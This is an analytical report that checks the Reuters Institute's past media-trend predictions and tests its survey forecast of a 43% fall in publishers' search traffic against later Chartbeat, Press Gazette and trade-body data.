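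| 2024 | Publishers don't share AI licensing money equally | Happened | AI companies mostly made deals with news agencies and national publishers |
| 2025 | Publishers renew calls for platforms to pay, as Australia plans a levy | Partly happened | The calls continued, but Australia had not imposed the levy by the end of the year |
| 2025 | More legal action against AI companies | Happened | The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in April |
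| 2025 | The *New York Times* and Canadian cases against OpenAI end in settlement or drag on | Happened | Neither had gone to trial by the end of the year |
| 2025 | Publishers or others seek redress for damage to their reputations by AI | Happened | The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April |
| 2025 | More intermediaries help publishers charge AI companies | Happened | Cloudflare began testing a payment system in July |
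| 2025 | The United States may ban TikTok | Partly happened | The app went offline for less than a day |
| 2025 | More laws restrict young people's use of social media | Happened | Virginia passed a law limiting use by under-16s |
| 2025 | X may face more fines or bans over its moderation | Partly happened | The European Commission fined X €120 million, but for other breaches |
| 2025 | More tension between X and Europe | Too vague | No measure of tension |
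| 2025 | More publishers put short vertical videos on their own sites and apps | Happened | The *New York Times* added a video tab to its app in October |
| 2025 | Bluesky does not replace X in the short term | Happened | X remained much larger |
| 2025 | Bluesky wins over journalists and finds an important niche | Partly happened | It passed 40 million accounts, but its net score fell from +38 to −11 |

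Several of these verdicts could reasonably have been different. The prediction about Threads, Meta's rival to X, is the only clear miss, and a more generous scorer might call it a partial success because Threads grew from 100 million to 275 million users between the two editions. But Newman had written that more news brands and well-known journalists would take Threads seriously, and by the end of 2024 more publishers planned to reduce their work on it than to increase it.

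Newman and Cherubini cautiously predicted that American users "could only have a short time left" on TikTok, because a law required its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, but they noted that Trump opposed a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and TikTok went offline in the United States the following night. It came back within a day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement, and he kept extending the delay for the rest of the year.

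"Partly happened" may be a slightly harsh verdict on the Australian prediction. Newman and Cherubini predicted renewed calls for payment and accurately reported that the government was planning a levy on the largest search and social platforms. The government was still consulting on the levy's design at the end of 2025, but Newman and Cherubini hadn't written that it would begin that year.

Newman and Cherubini's prediction about the *New York Times* copyright case was almost impossible to get wrong. It allowed for either a settlement or the case continuing, so only a judgment during 2025 would have disproved it. A judgment that soon was unlikely, because large copyright cases usually take several years and the newspaper had sued only in December 2023.

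### How much the tally can show

| Verdict | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Partly happened | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Did not happen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Too vague | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 12 | 19 |

Excluding the three vague predictions, ten of the remaining 16 fully happened (63%). Counting the five partial successes as correct raises the total to 15 (94%), so the result depends heavily on how a scorer treats them. One person assigned all the verdicts. A second scorer working separately would probably disagree about a few, and with so few predictions, each changed verdict moves the result by about six percentage points.

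The predictions also overlap, as three of the ten successes are about copyright cases against AI companies and are closer to one good judgement than to three. The evidence for the predictions about WhatsApp, Threads and Bluesky is the Institute's own survey of publishers' plans, which only indirectly measures a platform's importance for news.

Hedged wording makes the record look better. Newman used "could" or "may" in the original wording of four of the 19 predictions, including those about Threads and TikTok. Strictly speaking, a statement that something could happen isn't wrong if it doesn't. The tally treats each as a prediction that the event would happen, which is probably how most readers understood them.

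The bigger problem is that most of the successful predictions were easy. The *New York Times* had already sued OpenAI when Newman predicted more copyright cases. Meta had started selling its ad-free subscription two months before the 2024 edition came out. Australia had already passed a social media ban for under-16s when Newman and Cherubini predicted more such laws. They also named three companies that were already acting as intermediaries between publishers and AI companies. Someone who assumed that existing trends would continue would have got all ten right.

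Predictions of a real change did less well. TikTok survived, Australia's levy didn't arrive, and publishers lost interest in Threads and then in Bluesky.

The easy predictions are still useful as a briefing. A busy editor may not know which trends will matter in the coming year, and Newman picked out copyright cases and limits on young people's use of social media before either became as prominent as it is now. But these predictions are weak evidence that Newman can foresee a sudden change.

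The tally also leaves out subjects Newman and Cherubini didn't try to predict. Their 2025 chapter on search is about the danger that AI answers will take away publishers' traffic, but its three predictions are about government help, legal action and intermediaries, and none forecasts search traffic itself. Newman's undated warning about AI search a year earlier isn't among the 19 predictions because it was in the executive summary. A high score on the 19 is therefore no reason to trust a forecast of how much traffic publishers will lose.

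### Bolder predictions in 2016

The 2016 edition contained more predictions that could be clearly proven wrong, and several were. Newman expected Samsung to launch a phone that folded like a book, tablet sales to recover strongly, and almost every phone maker to include wireless charging as standard by the end of the year. Samsung's folding phone came out in 2019, tablet sales fell again in 2016, and Apple didn't add wireless charging to the iPhone until 2017.

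Newman told readers to look out for folding phones in 2016, three years too early. He repeated the prediction in the 2019 edition, and that time it was right. The timing would have mattered to a reader deciding whether to design a news app for folding screens.

The 2016 edition also listed possible company takeovers, introduced with "We could see any of the following". The list included the sale or break-up of Yahoo, and Verizon agreed to buy most of Yahoo's business that July. But nobody bought Twitter or the British broadcaster ITV that year, and Apple didn't buy either of the file-storage companies listed, Box and Dropbox. These examples are a selection, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 and 2025 tally. They show that mistakes are much easier to find when predictions name companies and set deadlines.

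### The cookies that stayed

The clearest error in the 2024 edition appeared outside the platform and search chapters. Newman assumed that Google would soon block third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, in its Chrome browser. He called their removal "imminent" and wrote that it was pushing more publishers to consider charging readers.

Google had just begun blocking the cookies for 1% of Chrome users and planned to block them for everyone from the second half of 2024. In April it postponed the change to 2025. In July it abandoned the plan and said it would let users choose instead. In April 2025 it decided not to introduce a new prompt for that choice.

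Newman was repeating Google's official timetable, which much of the advertising industry also believed. But Google had already missed two earlier deadlines, which was a good reason to write "planned" instead of "imminent". Counting this item would raise the clear misses from one to two. It would also break the rule for choosing predictions, because the other chapters contain many more assumptions and forecasts, some of which were right.

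### What would make a prediction scoreable?

Take the prediction in the 2025 edition that X "could also face more fines or bans" over its reluctance to remove or moderate content. Newman and Cherubini didn't specify who would impose the penalty, how large it would be or how likely they thought it was. A version that anyone could score might be:

*There is a 60% chance that the European Commission will announce a fine against X under the Digital Services Act by 31 December 2025.*

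This version has a named regulator, a specific law and a deadline, so anyone can check the Commission's announcements to see whether it came true. It also replaces "could" with a probability. Some readers might take "could" to mean a 20% chance and others 70%, and prepare differently as a result.

The Commission announced its fine on 5 December 2025, so the rewritten prediction would have come true. The fine was for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and not giving researchers access to data. If the prediction had specified a fine for failing to moderate content, it would have been false. Fixing the wording in advance would have allowed a verdict of true or false in the table instead of "partly happened".

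A probability also lets a scorer give more credit for confidence that turns out to be justified. A common method is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

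One score means little, because an event with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. The average over many predictions is more informative, especially when compared with the average for a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends will continue. If Newman and Cherubini had put a 95% chance on the *New York Times* case not reaching a judgment in 2025, they would have scored 0.0025, which is excellent. But most lawyers would have scored about the same, which would have shown that the prediction took little foresight.

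## How was the 43% forecast produced, and what does it claim?

The 43% forecast is the average of 268 executives' answers to one question in the 2026 edition's survey. The Institute did not model Google's plans or readers' habits to produce it. Taken literally, the forecast means that for every 100 visits search engines sent at the time of the survey, they would send 57 at the end of 2028.

In Question 5, respondents estimated "how traffic from search engines might have changed in three years time" by moving a slider between −100% (no search traffic) and +100% (double the traffic). The Reuters Institute gives the question's wording, the slider's range and the number of people who answered in a note with the result. Only 12 of the 280 people in the survey skipped the question.

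A slider records one number per person, but not how sure that person is. An executive who thought falls of 10% and 80% equally likely might have chosen −45%, as might one who was almost certain of a 45% fall. The finance chiefs in the Duke University survey also gave a low and a high figure, but the Reuters Institute's respondents didn't, so nobody will be able to check whether they were overconfident.

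### How far apart the answers were

Newman reports that a few optimists expected their company to lose less than 20% of its search traffic, while about a fifth of respondents expected a loss of more than 75%. A site that gets 10 million visits a month from search would keep more than 8 million in the first case and fewer than 2.5 million in the second.

The Institute hasn't published the median, the full distribution, or a breakdown by country or type of company. The median matters most, because the pessimistic fifth pulls the average down. If their answers averaged −80%, the other four-fifths must have averaged about −34%:

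(43 − 0.2 × 80) / 0.8 ≈ 34

That doesn't settle what the middle respondent expected. These two sets of answers both average −43% and both put a fifth of respondents at −80%:

- 80% of respondents answer −34%, and 20% answer −80%. The median is −34%.
- 45% answer −21%, 35% answer −50%, and 20% answer −80%. The median is −50%.

The second pattern is plausible, since −50% is an obvious place to stop a slider. "Publishers expect a fall of more than 40%" might therefore be true of most respondents or only a minority.

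The Institute could have compared Europe with everywhere else, or publishers that rely on subscriptions with those that rely on advertising. A breakdown by country would have been less useful, because most countries had too few respondents.

### What the wording leaves open

The question doesn't specify a starting level. The natural reading is the level when the respondent answered, in November or December 2025, but some people may have had the whole of 2025 in mind. Suppose a site's search traffic fell steadily from 100 to 67 during 2025, in line with the worldwide fall. A 43% drop from the year-end level leaves 38. A 43% drop from the year's average of about 84 leaves 48, which is only 29% below the year-end level.

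It is also unclear whether Google Discover counts as search. The survey listed Google Search and Discover separately in its question about planned effort, so some respondents probably treated them as separate here too. But people in the industry also use "search" for both. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) calls Google Search and Discover the two major referrers "within search". An audience manager who uses Chartbeat could reasonably have answered for the two combined.

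Newman treats the answers as forecasts for respondents' own companies, but the published question doesn't use the word "your". Anyone who answered about the whole industry was probably gloomier, since respondents were less confident about journalism than about their own business. The question also doesn't mention AI. Newman discusses the answers as a response to AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, but respondents could equally have been thinking of changes to Google's rankings or falling interest in news.

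An expectation can also differ from a planning assumption. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, told staff to plan as if search traffic were zero, after it had fallen by more than the company forecast in each of three years. But according to Search Engine Journal, he expects search to settle at a single-digit percentage of total traffic. An executive in this position could have moved the slider to −100% if they gave their planning assumption, or stopped well short of that if they gave their best guess. The word "expectation" suggests the best guess, though "might have changed" makes this less clear.

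### Why the average isn't a forecast for total traffic

In the average, every respondent counts equally, however many readers their site gets from search. In the total, a large site counts for more. Take two sites:

| Site | Search visits now | Expected change | Search visits in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 million | −20% | 72 million |
| Small | 10 million | −80% | 2 million |
| Combined | 100 million | −26% | 74 million |

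If a large site with nine times the search traffic of a small one expects a 20% fall, and the small one expects an 80% fall, the average expectation is a 50% fall. If both are right, their combined traffic falls by 26%. If their expectations were swapped, the average would still be a 50% fall, but the combined fall would be 74%. To turn the survey into a forecast for the industry, the Institute would have to weight each answer by the company's search traffic, which it doesn't seem to have collected.

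The falls that Chartbeat measured at small (60%), medium-sized (47%) and large publishers (22%) show the same effect. Their unweighted average is, by coincidence, also 43%, but the fall in the total must have been much closer to 22% because large sites have most of the page views. If large sites had 90% of the search traffic, medium-sized sites 8% and small sites 2%, the total would have fallen by about 25%.

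Axios described the falls by publisher size as two-year changes, but Chartbeat's own report labels them year on year, which fits its other figures better. In the year to December 2025, page views from Google Search fell 34% and those from Discover fell 16%. Discover provided about a third more page views than Search at the start, so the combined fall was about 24%. The falls by publisher size therefore probably cover one year and include Discover.

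If executives at large publishers expected smaller losses than those at small ones, the 43% overstates the fall in total search traffic implied by the survey answers. That seems likely, since small publishers had already lost the most, but the Institute doesn't publish answers by size of company.

### How steep a fall is 43% in three years?

A fall of 43% over three years is about 17% a year, because traffic that shrinks to 83% of its level three times in a row ends at 57%:

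1 − 0.57^(1/3) ≈ 0.17

The question covered only the end point, so a steady rate is just a convenient way to compare the answer with past falls. A 33% drop in the first year followed by 8% in each of the next two would also come to 43%. This table shows where search traffic would be after three years if various recent falls in the Chartbeat panel continued at the same pace:

| Recent fall | Rate per year | Fall after three years |
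|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, May 2023 to November 2025 | 9% | 25% |
| Europe, year to November 2025 | 17% | 43% |
| Worldwide, year to November 2025 | 33% | 70% |
| United States, year to November 2025 | 38% | 76% |

The respondents' average answer implies that the fall in traffic will either slow or speed up, depending on the period used for comparison. They look fairly hopeful against the latest worldwide figure, because their average implies a fall at about half that pace, but that figure is measured from a high point in November 2024. Since May 2023, traffic had been falling by about 9% a year, and the average answer implies nearly double that rate.

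The European row is the most relevant because most respondents work in Europe. A European executive who assumed that each of the next three years would be like the last one would have answered −43%, which matches the survey's forecast exactly. The worldwide row is a poorer comparison because only 40% of the sites in the Chartbeat panel are European and 31% are American.

Some of this match must be luck. Executives answered for their own companies, whose losses varied widely, and few can have seen Chartbeat's European total before the Institute published it. Still, the match means that special insight into AI isn't needed to explain the average answer. Extending recent trends would also fit publishers' past behavior, since their planned effort on Facebook and X moved in the same direction as those platforms' latest traffic in all three years with data.

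The fifth of respondents who expected to lose more than 75% were predicting roughly three more years of losses at the rate American sites had just experienced.

### How much of a site's traffic is at stake?

According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that covered the 2026 edition, news publishers got 13% of their "total referrals" from Google Discover, 7.3% from Google Search, 3.3% from Facebook and 0.3% from X.

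These four figures make sense as shares of all page views, including clicks between pages of the same site, but not as shares of referrals in the usual sense of visits from other sites. They add up to 24%, and if Google is by far the largest source of referrals, it is hard to see where the other three-quarters would come from. Chartbeat treats internal clicks as a separate traffic source, and they made up about 41% of page views on news and media sites from November 2025.

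A search share of 7.3% fits between two other Chartbeat figures. In *Why publishers should worry about growing reliance on Google Discover*, Buttle (2025) put search at 8% of publishers' overall traffic and Discover at 17% in August 2025. PPC Land (2026), in a later story on the Axios data, reported that Google Search had 5.8% of page views across Chartbeat's network by early February 2026.

If search brings 7.3% of page views, a 43% fall in search traffic would directly remove about 3% of all page views. The full loss would be larger, because some people who arrive from search go on to read other pages. Internal clicks account for 41% of page views. The other 59% are arrivals, either direct or from outside the site, and about 12% of those come from search (7.3 ÷ 59). If people who arrive from search click around as much as everyone else, losing 43% of them would remove about 5% of all page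 views. Total page views in Chartbeat's network fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal variation.

The implied loss of page views depends heavily on whether respondents included Discover. Search and Discover together bring in about 20% of page views, so a 43% fall in both would directly remove nearly 9% of the total, or about 15% counting the internal clicks that follow.

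These are averages for a panel dominated by large sites, and many publishers depend far more on search. Condé Nast gets about a quarter of its visits from search, according to PPC Land's story on the Axios data. A publisher that gets 40% of its traffic from search would lose about 17% of its total traffic if search traffic fell by 43%.

### How coverage changed the claim

The most common change was to leave out the word "search". PPC Land's opening sentence says media leaders anticipate losing "nearly half their remaining traffic", although the story later specifies search traffic. Tobitt wrote that respondents "expect traffic to decline by 43% on average", though the article's headline makes clear that the subject is Google. MediaPost's *Publishers Fear The 'Traffic Era' Is Over And Blame AI Search Summaries* (2026), a short summary of a *Guardian* story, says media bosses foresee that "web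 referrals will plunge", a term that also covers links from social networks and other sites. Across the Chartbeat panel, a 43% loss of all traffic would be roughly ten times as large as a 43% loss of search traffic.

PPC Land also presented the expectation as evidence about the future. It reported that publishers had lost half their Google Search traffic in two years, from 51% to 27% of referrals, and that the survey "confirms this trajectory shows no signs of reversing". A survey of expectations can show only what people expect. PPC Land misread the percentages as well, which come from an analyst named Shehata. He warned, according to MediaPost, that they are shares of Google's mobile traffic, not numbers of clicks. If search kept sending 51 visits while visits from the rest of Google grew from 49 to 138, search's share would still fall from 51% to 27%.

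PPC Land's story on the Axios data described the 280 respondents as "280 organizations", but the Institute has never published the number of organisations. Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, attributed the 33% fall in search traffic to AI Overviews and algorithm changes, though Newman had written that the role of AI Overviews was unclear. Search Engine Journal called the 43% a "projected decline", which makes it sound like the result of a calculation.

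The headline of the University of Oxford's announcement, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, matches the survey question, but in the text, media managers "fear" that referrals will almost halve. Question 5 didn't ask about fear, and fearing or worrying about a fall is different from forecasting one.

The Institute made some of these mistakes easier. Newman wrote that publishers expect search traffic to "almost halve", which somewhat overstates a fall that would leave 57% of it. The executive summary gives only the average, so a reporter who read nothing else would not have known that a fifth of respondents expected to lose more than 75%.

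### A poll of American newspapers

The only similar survey since then is much smaller. The consultancy Blue Engine Collaborative and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a nonprofit that supports local news, regularly poll newspaper executives. Their seventh poll was about Google, and Grant (2026) published the results in *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* on 12 August. About two-thirds of respondents expected search referrals to fall by 25% or more over the next 12 months, and the rest expected no change.

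Grant doesn't give the number of respondents to the August poll. The first poll in the series had 49 (Grant, 2025, *America's newspapers would like a word with journalism philanthropy*) and the third had 50 (Grant, 2026, *Dear AI*). If the August poll was about the same size, two-thirds of its respondents would be around 33 people. Some respondents may be volunteers, since Grant invites interested readers to send a note. At least three of the executives quoted in August had also taken part in March.

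The two surveys can be compared only roughly, because the Lenfest poll covers one year and the Reuters Institute's survey covers three. Two-thirds of the Lenfest respondents expected a fall of 25% or more. If they all expected exactly 25%, and the rest expected no change on average, the group's average forecast would be a fall of about 17%, the same yearly rate as in the Reuters Institute's survey. The true average was probably steeper, because "25% or more" includes larger falls.

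American newspaper executives had reason to be gloomier than the mostly European respondents to the Reuters Institute's survey, because search traffic to American sites had fallen more than twice as fast. Many also depend heavily on Google Search, which supplied more than a third of the traffic for a third of the respondents to the Lenfest poll, including the publisher of *The Santa Fe New Mexican*. Even so, Grant thought the executives might be "overly pessimistic", partly because news seems less exposed to AI Overviews than other subjects. Grant cites the advertising company Index Exchange, which found that requests to fill advertising slots fell by 7% in 2025 for news and politics, compared with an average fall of 14%.

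## Has search traffic since then followed the forecast?

Search traffic has probably fallen faster since the survey than the forecast implies. Google Search referrals to publishers in Chartbeat's network fell 40% in the year to July 2026, while the forecast fall of 43% over three years is equivalent to about 17% a year. But about five months of that year came before the survey closed, so it isn't certain how much of the 40% fall happened afterwards.

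### The path to −43%

If search traffic stood at 100 in late 2025 and then fell at a steady rate, its level after *t* years would be:

100 × 0.57^(*t*/3)

| Date | Level on a steady path |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 100 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 87 |
| Late 2026 | 83 |
| Late 2027 | 69 |
| Late 2028 | 57 |

The respondents gave only an end point, not this path, so a level of 70 in late 2026 would suggest that the forecast was too optimistic but wouldn't disprove it.

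### Shares of page views

The newest figure comes from one company, Ziff Davis, the American owner of CNET, PCMag and other technology, games and health sites. It said its organic Google referrals (visits from unpaid results) had fallen about 37% (Southern, November 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The comparison is probably with a year earlier, as is usual in company results. Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI, so it has a reason to stress the harm AI does, though a listed company takes a serious risk if it misleads investors about its traffic. Ziff Davis also pointed to a report on AI impressions in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. An impression is counted when a page appears, whether or not anyone visits it.

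Chartbeat's figures cover far more publishers. In October 2026 it published the share of page views that came from search engines in the third quarter, for ten regions of the world. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, compared them with the same quarter of 2025. The last column here is calculated from the two shares:

| Region | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Relative change |
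|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% | −43% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% | −38% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% | −32% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% | −30% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% | −29% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% | −25% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% | −24% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% | −19% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% | −15% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% | +12% |

The 43% figure for North America is another coincidence. It measures the fall in search's share of page views over one year, and a good part of that fall happened before the survey closed.

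These shares almost certainly include Google Discover. If they didn't, the average across Chartbeat's network in 2026 would be at least 12%, the lowest regional share in the table for that year, but Google Search alone supplied only 5.8% of page views in early February 2026. The table therefore tests the forecast on the assumption that respondents counted Discover as search.

Search's share of traffic can also fall without search traffic itself falling, as *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out. But Chartbeat says total traffic in its network has been steady, and if so, a fall in share is roughly the same as a fall in volume.

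Rijo lists North America's share for every quarter since the start of 2025: 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%. The survey took place in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the share was 16%. If total page views stayed level, search traffic in the third quarter of 2026 was at 75% of its level in the survey quarter (12 ÷ 16), compared with 87% on the forecast's steady path. Because the shares are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 81%.

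The starting point is a bigger problem than the rounding, because the 16% is a three-month average and the North American share was dropping quickly around the time of the survey. If the share was already down to 14% when respondents answered, the later level would be 86, almost exactly on the forecast path.

### Page views from Google Search

The 40% fall is a change in volume, so it doesn't depend on what happened to other sources. It comes from Chartbeat's 2026 Publisher Playbook, which uses two years of the company's data. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, reports that the playbook covers hundreds of publishers and that the fall was twice as steep as in the previous year. Chartbeat has a commercial interest because it sells software for tracking loyal readers, and the playbook promotes strategies for winning them. But the company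 counts page views directly and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss.

July 2025 is also a better starting month than November 2024, when the American election may have pushed search traffic up.

If the 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026 happened at a constant monthly percentage rate, traffic would have been at about 84% of its July 2025 level when the survey opened in November 2025. By July 2026 it would have been 29% below its November level, or at 71 on the forecast's scale, where November is 100. The steady path is at 88 by then.

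For search traffic to have been on the forecast path in July 2026, it must have fallen by 32% between July and November 2025 and by only 12% over the next eight months. This is possible, since search's share in North America dropped by about a quarter between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. But most of the year's decline would then have happened before the executives answered the survey.

*Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Discover referrals also fell faster than before. A respondent who counted Discover as search would therefore still have seen a decline. Direct visits, clicks within sites and "dark social" (links people share privately, which analytics software can't trace) all grew.

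### The largest American sites

Press Gazette used Similarweb's estimates to follow the 50 biggest American news sites from July 2023 to July 2026. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises the results. Organic search traffic fell 42% in the two years from July 2024, or about 24% a year. CNN's fell 61%, from 124.4 million visits a month to 48.4 million.

July 2024 was an unusual month for American news, which makes the fall look steeper. The choice of sites makes it look smaller, because Press Gazette picked the 50 that were biggest in July 2026 and so left out any site that had lost enough traffic to drop off the list.

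Search supplied about 31% of these sites' traffic on average in July 2023 and 30% in July 2026. The share barely changed because visits from every kind of source fell together. Total traffic to the 50 sites was down 37% from its peak in July 2024. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows a similar decline for top American news sites, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026.

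This casts some doubt on using Chartbeat's "steady" total for North America. If total page views there fell by 15% between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, as visits to the ten biggest American sites did in the year to July, the level of 75 would fall to 64.

Publishers' own accounts are gloomier but less precise. USA Today Co. executives blamed lower search referrals for recent losses, after monthly visits to *USA Today* fell from 203.5 million in November 2024 to 89.9 million in July 2026. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, went furthest in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (2026), describing the "total collapse of Google Search traffic" and writing that Google had basically stopped sending people to websites, including Axios. That may be how it feels at Axios, but Chartbeat's publishers as a group kept 60% of their search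 traffic after a 40% fall.

### The British projection of a halving by 2027

Google search traffic to leading British publishers was "set to halve" by the third quarter of 2027, according to a July 2026 headline about a study for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. That is more than a year before the Reuters Institute's forecast period ends. For the study, the consultancy DJB Strategies analysed 10.8 billion page views across 147 domains at eight publishing groups. The AOP's Richard Reeves presented the results in Press Gazette.

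The traffic data cover only the first six months of 2025. As Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, explains, organic Google referrals fell 7.1% between the first quarter and the second. The projection repeats that one change until half the traffic is gone:

0.929^9 ≈ 0.52 and 0.929^10 ≈ 0.48

Ten quarters after the first quarter of 2025 is the third quarter of 2027, so the arithmetic is right. Reeves's *AOP CRUNCH*, a review of an industry event, confirms that the "halving" is measured from the first quarter of 2025. The "halving" therefore includes losses from before the Reuters Institute's survey, and the study has no traffic data from after it.

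One quarterly change is a poor basis for a projection of two and a half years. Traffic varies with the seasons and the news, and the study has no earlier year for comparison. Google referrals rose 37% for sport and 22% for travel between the two quarters, which may be due more to the time of year than to AI. A small error in the quarterly rate also compounds over the projection. The halving would come in the second quarter of 2029 if the underlying quarterly fall was 4%, and in the fourth quarter of 2026 if it was 10%.

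The overall figure also hides a wide gap between types of publisher. Applying the AOP's method to each group gives these dates:

| Publishers | Quarterly fall | Traffic halves by |
|---|---|---|
| News | about 5% | Q3 2028 |
| All eight groups | 7.1% | Q3 2027 |
| Consumer and business-to-business | 18% | Q1 2026 |

By this method, the consumer and business titles would have lost half their Google traffic before the article came out. The AOP could have tested its projection against a full year of later traffic, but Reeves gives no later figures.

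The method doesn't support the headline, though Reeves adds the condition "if this trajectory is sustained". The AOP also had an interest in a striking result, since it represents publishers who want better terms from Google and AI companies. Still, the 7.1% figure is modest for a lobby group, since it amounts to 26% a year, less than the fall Chartbeat later measured.

For news publishers, the decline of about 5% a quarter compounds to roughly 19% a year and 46% over three years. That is close to what the Reuters Institute's respondents expected, which again suggests that they were extrapolating from recent experience.

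The breakdown by type of article is more useful than the projection. Referrals to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%, while those to ordinary news reports fell 4% and those to opinion pieces rose 4%. Finer categories, such as news interviews (up 63%), are probably too small for their changes to mean much.

### Reasons to expect a slower fall

Three months after the headline about traffic halving, David Buttle, who runs DJB Strategies and wrote the AOP study, argued that the decline could last longer. In *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026), he writes that Google's AI products still send readers to publishers, although the exchange is "substantially degraded", while ChatGPT is designed to satisfy people without sending them elsewhere. He argues that publishers will have more time to adapt the longer Google holds off rivals like ChatGPT.

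Buttle relies on a survey by the polling company Ipsos, which showed people different kinds of results page and asked whether they would click on at least one news or media link. With the AI Overviews figure that Reeves gives from the same research, the answers were:

| Type of result | Would click at least one link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | 41% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 34% |
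| ChatGPT | 26% |

If everyone moved from ordinary search to AI Mode and did as they said, publishers would lose only about a tenth of those visits, compared with more than a third if everyone moved to ChatGPT.

But people's stated intentions are not a reliable guide to what they click. In the Pew Research Center's study of actual browsing, people clicked on a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Ipsos asked a different question, about any news link, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 34% and 1%. Reeves also writes that AI Overviews "suppressed clicks by 18%" in the Ipsos research. This figure probably comes from the same stated intentions, not a separate measurement of behaviour, since 34% is about 17% lower than 41%.

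Better evidence comes from a randomised study cited by PPC Land, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8%. Even if an AI Overview appeared above every search, a cut of that size would fall just short of the forecast 43%. For losses to exceed the forecast, publishers would also have to lose clicks in other ways, perhaps because people use AI Mode or search less often.

The quarterly shares are another reason for caution about projecting the 40% fall forward. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, search's share didn't change in Latin America, Northern Europe, or Central and Eastern Europe. In North America it fell three points at the start of the year and has fallen only one since. A flat quarter or two could be a pause, but if the fall had continued at 40% a year, it should have been visible in these regions.

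Chartbeat's *Five lessons from a year's worth of audience data* notes that search still accounted for more than 20% of traffic to news sites after its 33% fall. This figure also seems to include Discover, because Google Search and Discover together supplied about that share. It is a good argument against giving up on search, but it doesn't measure how fast search traffic is falling.

American newspaper executives also think the worst is over. Grant thinks many have already been through the steepest part of the decline. But the same article cites losses of 25% to 50% among members of the Local Media Consortium, an alliance of local news companies.

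### Google's changes, regulators and courts

The future of search traffic depends on how often Google answers a question itself, and estimates of that vary. Press Gazette found AI Overviews on nearly a quarter of news-related searches in May 2024, while the Reuters Institute's 2026 edition reported them on about 10% of American results. AI Mode could matter more, since it replaces the list of links with a conversation. Reeves expects Google to make AI Mode central to search and thinks this could speed up the decline.

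During 2026 Google also made changes in publishers' favour. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, reports that it made links to original sources more prominent in its AI features, and introduced an option for sites to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google expanded the option after pressure from regulators in the UK, where DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, had told the competition authority that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025. (This is a worst case from a company asking for intervention, so it isn't an estimate of the typical loss.)

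The opt-out gives publishers some bargaining power, but it probably won't bring back many readers. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an answer from other sources and show it above the newspaper's link. Opting out would affect the answer only if most publishers covering the subject did it.

About 400 publishers, including the *Washington Post*, CNN and Axios, are in Google's pilot scheme for licensing news to its AI products, and Google is reportedly testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. These payments could make up for revenue lost as search traffic keeps falling, so a publisher could do better than it feared even if traffic falls more than forecast.

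Publishers have had less success in American courts. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google by Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, and by the education company Chegg. He also rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. A court order is therefore unlikely to change Google's results pages soon. Google still disputes that there is a general problem. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at the company, told the BBC that "the web is thriving".

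### How many people get news from chatbots?

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and found that 10% used AI chatbots for news, according to PPC Land. That is a large number of people for a new product, but still a minority of the public.

The 10% doesn't measure how many people see AI answers, because someone who reads an AI Overview on Google may not think of it as using a chatbot. Reading these overviews replaces clicks from search, so the low figure doesn't mean that AI has had little effect on search traffic. It does suggest that publishers' losses so far have more to do with changes inside Google and readers' other habits than with people leaving Google for ChatGPT.

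Those other habits are changing quickly. Jim Egan, the lead author, writes that social and video platforms are for the first time more popular news sources worldwide than either television or news organisations' own websites and apps. People who get their news from a video feed have less reason to search for it, and Google can't restore those visits by adding links. Chatbots send few readers to news sites, with generative AI supplying 0.4% of visits to the 50 big American sites in Press Gazette's analysis.

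### Which publishers are below the path?

This table puts the main measurements on a yearly basis:

| Measurement | Period | Fall | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, search share in North America | Q4 2025 to Q3 2026 | 25% | 32% |
| Chartbeat, Google Search referrals | July 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 40% |
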